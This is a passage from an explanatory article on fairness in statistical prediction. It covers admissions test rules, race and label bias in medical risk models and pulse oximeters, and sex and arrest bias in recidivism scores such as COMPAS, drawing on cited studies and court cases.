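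His ratio has a simple relation to two other rules of the period. With TP for true positives, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives:

TP/(TP + FN) = TP/(TP + FP) × (TP + FP)/(TP + FN)

The true positive rate, which Nancy Cole wanted to equalise across groups, is the share of admitted students who succeed multiplied by Thorndike's ratio. In 1973 Robert Linn wrote down a rule that equalises that share, though he did not recommend the rule. If any two of these three quantities are equal across groups, so is the third.

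Richard Darlington compared the rules by how strongly each allows a test to correlate with group membership, in a calculation that Hutchinson and Mitchell reproduce. For example, the rules can be compared for a test that has a correlation of 0.5 with college grades, when group membership has a correlation of 0.2 with those grades.

| Rule | Calculation | Fair correlation between test and group |
|---|---|---|
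| Cleary: one regression line fits both groups | 0.2 ÷ 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Thorndike: admissions match successes | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| No link between test and group among people with the same grades | 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.1 |
| No link between test and group at all | none | 0 |

Under Cleary's rule, the less accurately a test predicts, the more strongly it must correlate with group membership to count as fair. The first three rules agree when a test predicts perfectly, so the dispute is largely about who should bear the harm from a test's errors. Linn and others concluded that choosing a rule requires a value judgment. Petersen and Novick proposed that colleges state how much they value equal opportunity and then maximise expected benefit.

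### When scores are more reliable for one group

Economists reached the same problem by another route. Edmund Phelps in 1972, and Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain in 1977, treated a score as a noisy signal of ability. Let a group's ability A have mean μ, and let the score be S = A + ε, where ε is random error that averages zero. If both are normally distributed, expected ability given the score is

E[A | S] = (1 − γ)μ + γS, where γ = Var(A) / (Var(A) + Var(ε))

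The weight γ is the reliability of the score. The noisier the scores are, the further a college should move each estimate towards the group's average.

Suppose two groups both have an average ability of 100, but the test's reliability is 0.8 in the first group and 0.5 in the second. A score of 120 then implies an expected ability of 116 in the first group and 110 in the second, while a score of 80 implies 84 in the first and 90 in the second. The extra noise therefore hurts high scorers in the second group and helps its low scorers.

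Which group benefits overall depends on the cut-off. If a college admits anyone with an expected ability of at least 112, applicants from the first group need a score of 115 and those from the second need 124. If ability has a standard deviation of 15 in both groups, the college admits 19% of the first group and 13% of the second, although the groups are equally able. With a cut-off of 88, applicants from the first group would need a score of 85 and those from the second only 76.

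The college in this example takes group membership into account, and its estimates are correct on average at every score. Yet able members of the second group are less likely to be admitted than able members of the first. Ignoring group membership to remove this disparity would make the college's estimates less accurate.

The formula also accounts for the difference in level that arises when the test is equally noisy for the groups but their averages differ. Economists call it statistical discrimination when a decision-maker uses a group's average, or the test's reliability for that group, to judge its members.

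### Collecting better information

*Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Reich, 2021) shows that withholding group membership may not remove the disparity either. In its version of the model, the score is already the best prediction from the recorded features, and those features explain the whole difference between the groups' averages, so knowing the group would not improve the prediction. Yet a person with true ability a has an expected score of (1 − γ)μ + γa. This formula resembles the earlier one but predicts score from ability. With group means of 100 and 90 and γ = 0.8, two people with an ability of 120, one from each group, have expected scores of 116 and 114.

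A decision-maker who wants qualified people in both groups to have equal chances must therefore either select the lower-average group in a larger proportion than its share of the qualified, or make more accurate decisions about it. By the identity in the previous section, if Thorndike's ratio is no higher for that group than for the other, its share of successes among those selected must be at least as high. Affirmative action usually does the first. Reich calls the second "affirmative information", which means collecting more data about the group that uncertainty disadvantages.

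She tested the idea on lending, using a US census survey that recorded whether people paid their rent, mortgage and utilities. 93% of people with more than a high school education had paid, compared with 89% of the rest. Her basic model used only assets, debt and income, and it gave creditworthy people in the less-educated group a lower chance of a loan at every cut-off. She then either lowered that group's cut-off or gave the model many more facts about its members.

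Lowering the cut-off closed the gap more completely at first. When Reich then let the lender choose new cut-offs to maximise its profit, better information gave creditworthy less-educated people a higher chance of a loan than affirmative action did, except where defaults cost the lender little. It also left the other group's chances roughly unchanged.

Better information has drawbacks too. Data cost money, and where the cut-off is low, more accurate predictions can put more people below it. The information added in Reich's test included food security, family structure and use of social programmes, which many applicants would not want to share with a lender or a college.

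Requiring a test is one way to collect information about applicants, which should work best at selective colleges because their cut-offs are high. Marini and colleagues found that school grades alone had a correlation of 0.44 with college grades for Black students and 0.57 for white students. Adding the SAT raised these to 0.52 and 0.62, so the test helped more for Black students, whose school grades were less predictive. The SAT also tended to predict better than school grades at more selective colleges and worse at less selective ones.

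Many colleges made the tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic. Dartmouth College restored its requirement in 2024, after its researchers found that some disadvantaged applicants had withheld scores that would have helped them. In the signal model, when an applicant withholds a high score, the college has a less reliable record, so its estimate moves towards the average. Kizilcec and Lee warn that test scores correlate strongly with family background. Grades in Advanced Placement courses, which teach college-level material in high school, have a similar problem because some schools don't offer the courses. Requiring test scores can therefore give colleges more information and still favour applicants with better schooling.

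### Predicting who will graduate

Colleges also use models after admission, for instance to decide which students need support. Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024), in *Inside the Black Box*, tested such models on a national survey of students who were in tenth grade in 2002 and later attended four-year colleges. Four types of model used 27 common features to predict whether a student would have a bachelor's degree eight years after high school. They were right about 77% of the time. One of them, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, made these errors:

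| Students | Graduates whom the model expected to fail | Non-graduates whom the model expected to graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 6% | 73% |
| White | 12% | 65% |
| Black | 19% | 33% |
| Hispanic | 21% | 28% |

Even an accurate model would produce some difference in error rates, because graduation rates ranged from 56% for Black students to 73% for Asian students. The harm from the errors depends on how the college uses the predictions. If it turns away applicants who are predicted to fail, Black and Hispanic students who would have graduated are harmed most. If it offers those applicants tutoring instead, it misses most of the white and Asian students who need help. Gándara and colleagues make a similar point about financial aid, where pessimistic predictions could direct more money to minority students.

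They then tried four methods of reducing the disparities. Giving more weight to successful minority students in the training data had little effect. The most effective method built a fairness constraint into the training, but none of the four removed the disparities completely.

Adding race to the features may not help much either. Gándara and colleagues cite one study in which including race and other protected attributes did not change accuracy and improved fairness only modestly, and another in which removing such attributes changed performance by less than 1%. These results are compatible with the admissions simulation, because when a group makes up a tenth of the sample, a model can rank its members much better while its overall accuracy barely changes.

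### What US law permits since 2023

When Kleinberg and colleagues wrote in 2019, US colleges could consider race only to promote diversity. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* "banned race-conscious college admissions", as Okafor writes in *The Myth of Colorblind Fairness*. The Court held that the admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina violated the Civil Rights Act and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It left open whether military academies may consider race.

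Colleges may still consider what applicants write about how race affected their lives. A college can give credit for the courage of someone who overcame discrimination, for example, but it has to judge that person's own experience and character. It may not use essays to restore the racial preference that the Court struck down. The ruling did not bar colleges from considering family income or the quality of an applicant's school.

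The Court's reasoning rules out most of the methods used in the simulated admissions office, although the case did not involve a prediction model. A college cannot give applicants different predictions because of their race or rank them on separate lists by race. Pre-processing is probably ruled out too, because it adjusts each applicant's record according to race. A college could use the race-blind model only with a single list, whereas the model's 7% result came from using separate lists. The college could also collect more information about schools and neighbourhoods if it did so for applicants of every race.

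## Family cancer history, oxygen readings and health costs

Medical records can be less accurate for one group than for another. Clinics record relatives' cancers less completely for Black patients, and oxygen sensors tend to read higher on dark skin. Hospitals that measure illness by spending underestimate how ill Black patients are. Whether a model should have access to race depends on which of these errors is present.

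Random errors, or noise, weaken the link between a medical record and the outcome, as they do for test scores. A record is shifted if, for the same true value, it is on average δ higher in one group. A reading of x in that group then means the same as x − δ in the other, so the groups' lines differ in level. Subtracting δ corrects a shift, but no adjustment recovers the information lost to noise. An error in the label, unlike noise or a shift in the record, changes what the model learns to predict.

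### Family history that predicts cancer in only one group

People with close relatives who had cancer are often at higher risk themselves, so doctors may screen them earlier or more often. Whether the relatives' cancers are recorded depends on what the patient knows and whether a clinician asks. Chavez-Yenter, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History*, examined the records of 522,105 primary care patients in two US health systems. In the Utah system, 42.8% of white patients and 17.3% of Black patients had a family history of cancer on file. In the New York system, the figures were 33.8% and 24.4%. The gaps appeared both among patients who had cancer themselves and among those who didn't, so different cancer rates among patients probably don't explain them.

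Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied how such gaps affect predictions of colorectal cancer. They used a survey of 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74, 69% of them Black, mostly from community health centres in the southeastern United States. Among Black participants, 5.9% reported a parent or sibling with colorectal cancer, compared with 8.4% of white participants. Black participants were also more likely not to know their family history (7.2% versus 4.4%). Within ten years, 1.5% of Black and 1.3% of white participants developed the disease.

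The odds of cancer are the chance of getting it divided by the chance of not getting it. After adjusting for age, white participants who reported an affected relative had 1.74 times the odds of those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.38). For Black participants the ratio was 0.98 (0.72 to 1.29), so the same answer did not help predict their risk.

Under-recording weakens a slope by mixing people at higher risk into the group with no recorded history. Suppose 10% of people have an affected relative and a 2% risk, while everyone else has a 1% risk. If half of these family histories go unrecorded, the risk among people without a recorded history rises from 1% to 1.05%, and the ratio of the two risks falls from 2 to 1.9.

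This small change suggests that simple under-recording cannot explain the whole result. Suppose the true odds ratio for Black participants were also 1.74, and 20% of them had an affected relative but only 5.9% reported one. The recorded ratio would still be about 1.57, well above the interval that Zink and colleagues found. False reports distort the ratio more, because they add people at ordinary risk to a small group. In this hypothetical example, if 5% of people without an affected relative also reported one, the ratio would fall to 1.45. Selective recording could also matter, because people with better access to care might both know more about their relatives and have precancerous growths removed in time.

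### What the race term does

Zink and colleagues compared a race-blind model with one that included race. Both used age, sex, family history, past screening and habits such as smoking. With F = 1 for a recorded family history and B = 1 for a Black participant, the race-aware model has the form

log odds = b₀ + b₁F + b₂B + b₃FB + other features

The interaction term b₃FB is zero for everyone except Black participants with a recorded history, so it lets the slope for family history differ for Black participants. Converted to odds multipliers, the coefficients are 1.80 for b₁, 1.38 for b₂ and 0.564 for b₃. A recorded history multiplies a white participant's odds by 1.80 and a Black participant's by 1.80 × 0.564, or about 1.02. The race-blind model used a multiplier of 1.26 for everyone, which is too low for white participants and too high for Black participants.

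The race-blind model also underpredicted risk for Black participants and overpredicted it for white participants, and adding race improved calibration in both groups. The usual measure of accuracy, the AUC, rose only slightly, from 0.606 to 0.613 overall and from 0.608 to 0.611 among Black participants. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random person who develops the disease above a random person who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

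The ranking changed more. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half with the highest predicted risk under the race-blind model and 74.4% under the race-aware one. If doctors screened the people at the top of the list, removing race would therefore mean screening fewer Black patients, which is relevant to the wider dispute over taking race out of clinical equations. Little of the increase can come from the interaction term, since 94% of Black participants had no recorded family history. It comes mainly from b₂, which raises the predictions for that 94%. Zink and colleagues attribute their higher risk to differences in screening, access to care and environment, as well as to unrecorded family history.

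They considered three rival explanations for the difference in slope:

- The model might lack other causes of cancer that correlate with race. They added education, household income and health insurance.
- Participants might misreport family history in other ways. They treated "don't know" as a separate answer, and then as a "yes".
- The data might miss some cancers. They tried other definitions of the outcome.

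Family history remained more predictive for white participants in each check. This makes the difference in slope more credible, but none of the checks compares the answers with relatives' medical records, so they cannot show how much of the difference is due to misreporting.

Adding race also doesn't help identify which Black patients have an unrecorded family history of cancer. It raises the risk estimate for every Black patient without a recorded history, whereas asking patients about their relatives could separate those at high risk from the rest.

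A model with more race terms is not always better either. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, predicted whether colorectal cancer would return after surgery in 4,230 patients. Their race-blind model overstated the risk for low-risk Black patients and understated it for high-risk ones. Adding race, and letting its effect vary with the stage of the cancer, largely corrected this. Letting race interact with every feature made calibration worse overall and especially poor for the 490 Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients, probably because estimates from so small a group are unstable. Better calibration did not always lead to better decisions. With a predicted risk of 5% as the cut-off for closer monitoring, the simpler race-aware model had a higher net benefit than the race-blind one for Hispanic and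 Asian patients, but a lower one for Black and white patients.

### Oxygen readings that shift with skin tone

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen. It shines red and infrared light through the finger and compares how much of each gets through as the blood pulses. It then converts the resulting ratio into a percentage with a formula that the maker fitted to volunteers.

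In *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, Benner, Goel and Rea (2026) trace the error to the light source. The diodes in these devices emit a band of wavelengths, and the skin pigment melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly. Red light therefore has a longer average wavelength after passing through dark skin, and at that wavelength oxygen makes less difference to how much light blood absorbs. This lowers the ratio, which the formula converts into a higher reading. Since about 85% of the volunteers typically have light skin, the formula suits light skin best.

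Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five pulse oximeters that the National Health Service in England had given to COVID-19 patients to use at home. They compared 11,018 readings with blood samples from 903 patients in intensive care, and measured skin tone with an optical instrument instead of inferring it from ethnicity. At the same true oxygen saturation, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for a patient with typical dark skin than for one with typical light skin.

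NHS guidance told patients to seek medical help if their oxygen reading was 94% or lower. Among patients whose true saturation was 92% or lower, the share with a reading above 94% ranged across the devices from 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin and from 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. On each device, this share was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high for dark skin as for light skin. False alarms were less common on dark skin, because a shift towards higher readings has the same effect as a lower cut-off.

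A small shift has such a large effect because many readings from patients with low oxygen lie close to the cut-off. If their readings average 92%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, about 16% of the readings are above 94%. Raising every reading by one point nearly doubles this share, to 31%.

Benner and colleagues approach the question from the other side, by asking what a given reading means. They define hidden low oxygen as a true saturation below 88% when the reading is at least 92%. They assume that the device's errors follow a normal distribution and take their mean and standard deviation from earlier studies that grouped patients by race. With Φ as the standard normal distribution function, the chance of a true saturation below 88% at a reading of 94% is

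1 − Φ((94 − 88 − mean error) / standard deviation)

For the same reading, this gives a risk of 14% for Black patients (mean error 1.16, standard deviation 4.48) and 7% for white patients (mean error 0.44, standard deviation 3.80).

Only part of this difference comes from a shift in the mean error. If white patients had the mean error of Black patients but kept their own standard deviation, their risk would be 10%. If they had the standard deviation of Black patients but kept their own mean, it would be 11%. Subtracting a fixed amount from Black patients' readings would therefore leave a good part of the gap. The estimate is rough because the formula ignores how common low oxygen is and assumes that errors are the same at every saturation, whereas Martin and colleagues found that the devices read too high at low saturations and too low at high ones. Still, the model's overall result, a risk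 2.1 times as high for Black patients, is close to the 1.84 in the pooled studies.

No single correction would suit every device, and a correction by race would miss differences in skin tone within each race. Martin and colleagues recommend giving more weight to trends than to single readings, especially for patients with darker skin. Their patients were critically ill, and poor blood flow to the fingers can make the bias worse, so the errors may be smaller among people at home.

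### What regulators and device makers have done

The international standard for pulse oximeters requires tests on only ten people and doesn't mention skin tone. It judges accuracy by a single number, A_RMS, which combines the mean error with the scatter:

A_RMS = √(mean error² + standard deviation²)

A_RMS squares both the mean error and the standard deviation, so the larger of the two dominates. If the standard deviation stays at 3.80, raising the mean error from 0.44 to 1.16 increases A_RMS only from 3.83 to 3.97. In Benner and colleagues' model, the same change raises the risk of hidden low oxygen at a 94% reading from 7% to 10%. Martin and colleagues found no consistent relation between A_RMS and skin tone in their data, despite the large differences in missed cases.

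In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that makers of pulse oximeters test them on at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin. Sleep Review reports an analysis which found that only 25% of the summaries the agency has published for cleared devices since 2016 contained any term related to race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the recommendation.

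The FDA issued a new draft of its guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, in January 2025. According to MedTech Dive, the agency asks for at least 150 participants in three skin-tone groups, with at least a quarter of the participants in each group. Undark (2025) reported that the agency also proposed to publish a list of the devices that pass and to review data on existing devices within 30 days. The agency still described the guidance as a draft on its website in June 2026, and even a final version would not bind manufacturers. Martin and colleagues think the draft's limits are too loose. In the range of saturations they studied, the limits would allow a difference of 1.5 points between light and dark skin, about as large as the worst they observed.

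Manufacturers have started to advertise accuracy across skin tones. Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reports an A_RMS of 1.6% across diverse skin tones for the new Philips device. That is good overall accuracy, but an A_RMS cannot show whether the device misses low oxygen more often in one group. Medtronic has obtained clearance for a signal processor designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones.

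Benner and colleagues argue that recruiting more diverse volunteers would only change who gets wrong readings. A formula fitted mostly to dark skin would read too low on light skin and cause false alarms. They propose single-wavelength light sources, such as lasers, and estimate that these would reduce hidden low oxygen by 83% among Black patients and 65% among white patients. They made this estimate by drawing a line through the average errors of two groups and extending it to skin without melanin, so only a working device could confirm it. Lasers would also need safeguards against heating the skin.

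### Health costs as the label

Many US hospitals offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use commercial risk scores to choose which patients receive them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores, features and later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital. The algorithm used age, sex, insurance, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year.

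The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney disease and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The algorithm was nevertheless nearly calibrated within groups for the outcome it predicted. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. With R for the score:

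E[cost | R, Black] ≈ E[cost | R, white]

E[illness | R, Black] > E[illness | R, white]

Both statements are true because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of illnesses. Everyone in the data had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty still makes it harder to reach a doctor or take time off work, and that distrust and doctors' biases also reduce the care Black patients receive. A calibration check would have missed the problem because it compares the score with the same label the developers used to build the score.

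To see how much the label mattered, they trained three models with the same method, excluding race from each. The table describes the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
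| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from costs to illness nearly doubled the Black share, but the selected patients accounted for less of the hospital's spending, which matters if the programme exists to save money. The article also describes a rise in the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, but that comes from a simulation. The simulation replaces healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin are equally ill, an equality that no retrained model achieved.

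The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. A label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Human review had done much less. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling patients whose scores were in the top 45%. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%.

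Illness counts are also flawed, because they include a chronic condition only after a doctor diagnoses it. If Black patients see doctors less often, the new label probably still understates their needs. Under the consensus recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, those who publish health data should flag labels with a high risk of bias, such as cost used as a stand-in for need.

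### When access to race helps

Zink and colleagues improved their predictions by adding race, but the same step can make a model with a biased label worse. Take patients who share the same recorded features, of whom a share p is Black. Let t be the difference between the Black and white averages of the true outcome, and ℓ the same difference in the label. If the model learns the label's averages exactly, giving it race changes its average squared error on the true outcome by

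p(1 − p) · ℓ(ℓ − 2t)

A negative result means that adding race improves predictions. If the label is unbiased, ℓ equals t and the result is −p(1 − p)t², so adding race helps wherever the groups differ. This holds even if a feature is mismeasured, however noisy or shifted it is, because the model can learn from the outcomes what the feature means in each group. If the label is biased, adding race helps only when the true difference has the same sign as the recorded one and is more than half as large.

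Adding race to a model that predicts health costs can make it a worse measure of need. Suppose that Black and white patients with the same illnesses each need $10,000 of care, but the hospital spends only $8,200 on each Black patient. If the groups are equally large, a race-blind model predicts $9,100 for everyone. A race-aware model predicts $10,000 for the white patients and $8,200 for the Black patients, so its average squared error in estimating need is twice as large. It also ranks these Black patients below white patients who need only $9,000 of care.

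Adding race to the actual algorithm would probably have made little difference, since care for Black patients cost slightly more than care for white patients with the same score. The algorithm's inputs already included past costs, which reflect the same unequal access to care, so leaving out race did not prevent the bias.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove more generally that leaving out a feature improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people who are alike in the other features, that feature correlates positively with the label and negatively with the outcome, or the reverse. The proof assumes that the prediction is linear in that feature. Label errors can cause this problem when they vary with the features, as when police arrest people more readily in some neighbourhoods, but not when they are random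 noise unrelated to the features.

A test of the idea compared two models on a synthetic version of the hospital data. One model predicted costs from 150 features, and a simpler one used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the simpler model selected more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more Black patients. But it left out past costs, age and sex as well as race, so the test doesn't show the effect of removing race alone.

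Oximeter errors can distort a feature in one model and the label in another. If a model predicts blood test results from oximeter readings, adding skin tone lets it correct for the errors. However, sleep clinics often use oximeters to grade sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports a study that used airflow measurements to define breathing events. Scoring by oxygen levels identified about 20% fewer of these events in Black participants than in white participants. A model trained on oximeter-based grades, with race as a feature, could wrongly learn that Black patients have milder disease.

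To use the formula, an analyst can get the recorded difference ℓ from the data, but finding t requires some measurement of the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a subset of people. Even if the subset is too small to train a model, it may be large enough to show which features to leave out.

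## Criminal history in risk scores for women and men

Criminal courts in the United States often consult a score that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. Judges use such scores when deciding bail and sentences, and parole boards use them when deciding whether to release someone. Developers usually fit and test the scores against new arrests, because nobody has a record of all crimes.

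COMPAS relies largely on criminal history and makes limited use of facts that can change, such as substance abuse and criminal associates, according to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It rates defendants from one to ten on three scales, for misconduct before trial, general recidivism and violent recidivism. The report on Eric Loomis listed 12 earlier arrests, four arrests or charges while on probation and at least five returns to custody from parole. Age also matters. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) shows that in Broward County, Florida, the chance of a new charge within two years falls with age. Wisconsin's corrections department warns that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will score medium or high for violence even without a violent offence.

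### Women with the same score as men

In 2016 Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Christopher Lowenkamp published a test of the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), a US federal tool that does not use sex as a factor. Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* summarises their results for 14,310 federal offenders. Men were 1.53 times as likely as women with the same score to be arrested again, and 2.27 times as likely to be arrested for a violent crime. Among people with a "moderate" score of 10 to 12, 52% of men and 37% of women reoffended. The score predicted arrest about equally strongly in both sexes, so arrest rates rose with the score at a similar rate for men and women, but were higher for men.

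If women make up 15% of the people with a moderate score, a sex-blind model blends the women's and men's rates into a prediction of about 50% for everyone. This prediction is 13 points too high for the women and two points too low for the men. A judge who jailed everyone with a predicted risk of at least 45% would jail all of these women using the sex-blind score, but none of them using a score that included sex.

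Women scored about a third of a standard deviation lower than men on the PCRA, entirely because they had shorter criminal records, but this difference was too small to account for their lower arrest rate. Federal officers use the PCRA to decide who needs intensive services, so overestimating a woman's risk there mostly misdirects effort, while the same error at sentencing could send her to prison.

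Corbett-Davies and Goel found the same pattern in Broward County. Of the defendants with a COMPAS score of seven, more than 60% of the men and fewer than 50% of the women reoffended. Across the scale, women reoffended about as often as men who scored two points lower. A court that took sex into account could therefore detain fewer people without any increase in crime. *Comparing meters to yards*, which uses data on 241,596 people in ten states, reports that risk tools also often place girls in a higher category than their risk warrants.

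All of these figures depend on what police and courts recorded. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* that the chance that police learn of a crime can vary with a person's sex, race and age. If police are less likely to catch or arrest women, part of the gap between the sexes comes from errors in the label.

### How the Loomis court treated sex

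Prosecutors charged Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three scales. The judge mentioned these scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history when ruling out probation, and imposed consecutive terms of four and seven years. On appeal, his lawyer, Rosenberg (2015), argued first that a score based partly on gender violates the right to due process.

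In State v. Loomis, the two sides disagreed about how the COMPAS risk model uses sex, because Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, kept the method secret. Loomis, the defendant, thought the model used sex as a predictor of crime. The state replied that the model scores everyone in the same way and then compares each person with others of the same sex.

A model that uses sex as a predictor gives a woman a lower score than a man with the same record. Comparing people only with others of their own sex tends to give her a higher score than him, because the same record ranks higher among women than among men. For example, a record might rank above those of 60% of men but 80% of women. The woman would then get the higher score, although the man is more likely to be arrested again.

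The Wisconsin Supreme Court did not decide which account was right. It held that a tool that ignores sex misclassifies both men and women, and that using sex "promotes accuracy that ultimately inures to the benefit of the justice system". This reasoning fits the first method better than the second. The court also found that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex. It allowed courts to consider COMPAS scores as long as they do not determine the sentence. It also required written warnings, including one that researchers have questioned in some studies whether the scores disproportionately label minority offenders as high risk.

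Loomis's main objection was that an accurate generalisation about a sex can still be unconstitutional. He cited *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21. The state had statistics about young men's drinking, but the Court refused to let generalities about groups override equal protection. The Wisconsin court left this constitutional question open because Loomis had argued only from due process.

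Another objection is that people cannot choose their sex and should not get longer sentences for it. The legal scholar Sonja Starr notes that a tool which includes sex will always rate a man as higher risk than an otherwise identical woman. Richard Frase and colleagues reply that lower sanctions for women can be fair as long as men's sanctions are proportionate to their offences and prior convictions. On that view, the offence sets the maximum sentence, and sex can only reduce a sentence below that maximum.

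Some rules go beyond giving sex a different weight and use separate procedures for men and women. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools* (2025) quotes an Oregon regulation on how widely officials notify the public about registered sex offenders. Officials assign men a notification level based on their score on a tool called Static-99R. They may put a woman in the lowest level without using the tool, unless specific evidence suggests a higher risk.

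### What an arrest says about behaviour

The case for including sex rests on accuracy, but accuracy gives little reason to include race. In a separate study of more than 34,000 federal offenders, Skeem and Lowenkamp found that a given PCRA score meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest for Black and white people, so adding race would have changed the predictions little. But both the criminal history feature and the label were based on arrests, which policing can distort.

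Suppose that police make an arrest for 20% of offences in one neighbourhood and 10% in another. A person with two arrests has then committed about ten offences in the first neighbourhood, or about 20 in the second. If two such people go on as before, each can expect two more arrests. A score based on past arrests is therefore calibrated for new arrests, even though the person in the second neighbourhood commits twice as many crimes. Checking the score against arrest data would not reveal this difference, because the distortion in past arrests (the feature) cancels the distortion in new arrests (the label).

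Adding neighbourhood to the model can worsen its predictions of offending. Past arrests are a noisy record of behaviour, so living in a heavily policed area still helps to predict new arrests. Of two people with the same record, the model therefore rates the one from the more heavily policed area as riskier, although the same record there implies less offending. In simulations by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, adding neighbourhood always improved predictions of arrest, but it worsened predictions of offending when neighbourhood had little effect on behaviour.

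Zilka and colleagues tried to estimate the size of the distortion in practice. They calculated scores on four tools in current use for 10,000 people from the arrest records of Harris County, Texas. Black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than white people of the same sex, similar age and similar arrest record. The researchers then used two national surveys to estimate undetected crimes, dividing the arrests in each group by the share of crimes that lead to arrest, and added simulated offences to people's records. Among people with similar expanded records, the gap rose to between 4.5 and 11.0 points. The result depends on applying national arrest rates to one county and on how the researchers distributed the simulated crimes.

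The difference is clearest for drug offences. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, cite survey figures in which Black people make up 12.5% of illegal drug users and 29% of drug arrests. These figures imply nearly three times as many drug arrests per Black user as per user of any other race, though drug arrests also include arrests for dealing.

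For this reason, some researchers prefer to predict arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion. Those records are also biased, but usually in the opposite direction. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 states, each with one offender and one victim.

| Offence | Arrests, white offenders | Arrests, Black offenders |
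|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |

Differences between places explain much of the gap. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and 5% of those by white offenders. Within each city, arrest rates for Black and white offenders were similar. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less.

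So no single correction for race would suit every tool. Arrests probably overstate Black defendants' relative risk of committing drug crime and may understate their relative risk of committing assault and robbery. A score that predicts "any new arrest" combines these errors in proportions that depend on local policing.

### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants in Broward County. They counted scores of five or more as high risk. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely to have a low-risk score.

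Northpointe replied that a high-risk score was right about equally often for Black and white defendants. Other researchers found the scores roughly calibrated by race. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed both sides' findings in data on 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. She also found that error rates differed between the two groups at every cut-off score she used.

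Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had kept non-reoffenders only if two years of follow-up were available, but had not applied the same rule to reoffenders. The data therefore contained too many reoffenders, which inflated the base rates of reoffending. Reoffenders began to outnumber non-reoffenders at a score of about 5.3 in the original data and about 6.9 in the corrected data.

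*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) tests whether a score fits the outcome it should predict better than it fits an attribute it should not measure. COMPAS passed this test for race but failed it for being under 25. Age could still contribute to racial differences in scores, because the Black defendants in Broward County were younger on average.

### Why the two standards conflict

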